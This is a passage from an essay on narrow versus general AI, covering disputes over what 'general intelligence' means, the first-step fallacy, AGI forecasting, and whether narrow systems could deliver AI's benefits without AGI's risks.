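Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every possible environment. They argue that a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They suggest that people feel that their intelligence is general because they don't notice their blind spots.

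Like Block's lookup table, the appeal to unlimited memory tells us little about what anything can do in practice. But the fraction of all possible problems that a system can solve is also a poor measure of generality, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn, so no person or machine could do well on them. By any ordinary standard, people can learn a very wide range of things, including plumbing, Portuguese and chess.

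Part of this disagreement is about words. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at anything people can do, which many would call AGI. They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence and mainly object to calling it "general".

### The first-step fallacy

People who think a task requires general intelligence may underestimate what narrow AI can do. The opposite mistake is to treat every narrow success as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

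Mitchell's examples include Deep Blue, which people called the first step of an AI revolution, and Watson, which IBM described as a first step into a new era of computing.

Both mistakes come from treating skill at a difficult task as a measure of general ability. Someone who believed, like Newell, Shaw and Simon, that chess held the core of human intellect would expect no narrow program to win at chess. Once a program had won, the same person would expect human-level AI to follow soon.

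How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Mitchell points out that playing chess has often been easier for machines than things people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Some narrow successes have led to more general systems. For example, work on translation produced the transformer, which more general systems now use. Judging whether a success is a step towards general intelligence requires checking whether its method works on other tasks, which is also the test in Chow's definition of AI-completeness.

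*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a long-running disagreement about how narrow AI relates to general intelligence. Most of the researchers who had attended conferences on AGI since 2006 thought that general intelligence was different in kind from narrow AI. Many of those who became interested in AGI after the success of neural networks expected gradual improvements to lead to it. The progress of language models since then seems to support the second group. But these models were already fairly broad in 2023, so their progress doesn't show that improving a chess program would have had the same effect.

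### Forecasts

Forecasters should therefore predict when a machine will do a particular task separately from when a machine will have general intelligence. A forecast that AGI is thirty years away is no reason to expect people to keep doing the task until then, and if a narrow system learns the task next year, that isn't by itself a reason to expect AGI any sooner.

Progress in narrow AI might still hint at how fast general AI will improve. Grace (2015) noted in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two decades. She thought this suggested that general AI would also need some time to get from the level of the least skilled workers to that of an AI researcher.

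Grace also explained why board games might be misleading. Each doubling of computing power gave chess programs only about 30 to 60 Elo points. People would gain about 300 points if their brains doubled in size, according to a very rough calculation from the link between brain size and intelligence. If general AI's gains from more hardware were closer to those brains seem to get from greater size, it might pass through the human range faster than chess programs did.

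General-purpose models have improved much faster on some tests. They went from failing at olympiad geometry to reported perfect scores on the whole olympiad in about two years, and their best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to more than 50% in six months. These are particular tests, and companies may have trained their models for them. But given these gains, four decades looks like a poor estimate of how long general-purpose models need to pass through the range of human ability.

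A forecast about a task also has to specify what the task includes. MYCIN did very well at choosing antibiotics from a list of symptoms, but treating a patient with cholera involves more than that. Hinton's forecast for radiologists failed because reading scans is only one of the tasks in their job. A more useful forecast would be that a program will read a certain kind of scan, at a stated error rate, with no radiologist checking the results.

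### Getting the benefits without AGI

Some people hope that narrow systems could provide most of the benefits of AI without the dangers of AGI. Drexler's proposal for a collection of AI services was one version of this. The results in driving and breast screening give that hope some support, since safer taxis and fewer readings by radiologists don't require AGI.

But giving up general-purpose models would be a loss, especially in translation and mathematics. A complete ban would also remove the models from which some of the best specialized systems are built, such as Qwen-MT-Lumen and part of Waymo's driving software.

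A less drastic policy would let companies train broad models but limit what the finished products can do. This would fit the definition El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer, under which a system is specialised if its users can request only a few kinds of task, however complicated it is inside. Companies would still have the broad models, though, so the policy would work only as well as the rules for who can use those models and for what.

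El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for putting more restrictions on some specialised models than on models that claim to be general. They compare this to letting a general practitioner operate on a patient's eye more freely than an eye surgeon. The complaint is reasonable if both models do the same work, but a specialised model that helps decide who goes to jail may need stricter rules than a general-purpose model that helps people write letters. Regulators need to consider how people use a system as well as how many things it can do.

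Narrow systems can be dangerous too. A recommendation algorithm on a social media site may only choose which posts to show each user. It learns from the behaviour of similar users, so people who control many fake accounts can influence what real users see. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that these systems affect what billions of people read every day and can threaten democracies by amplifying hate speech that people then act on. Keeping such a system narrow wouldn't solve the problem, because it is already narrow.
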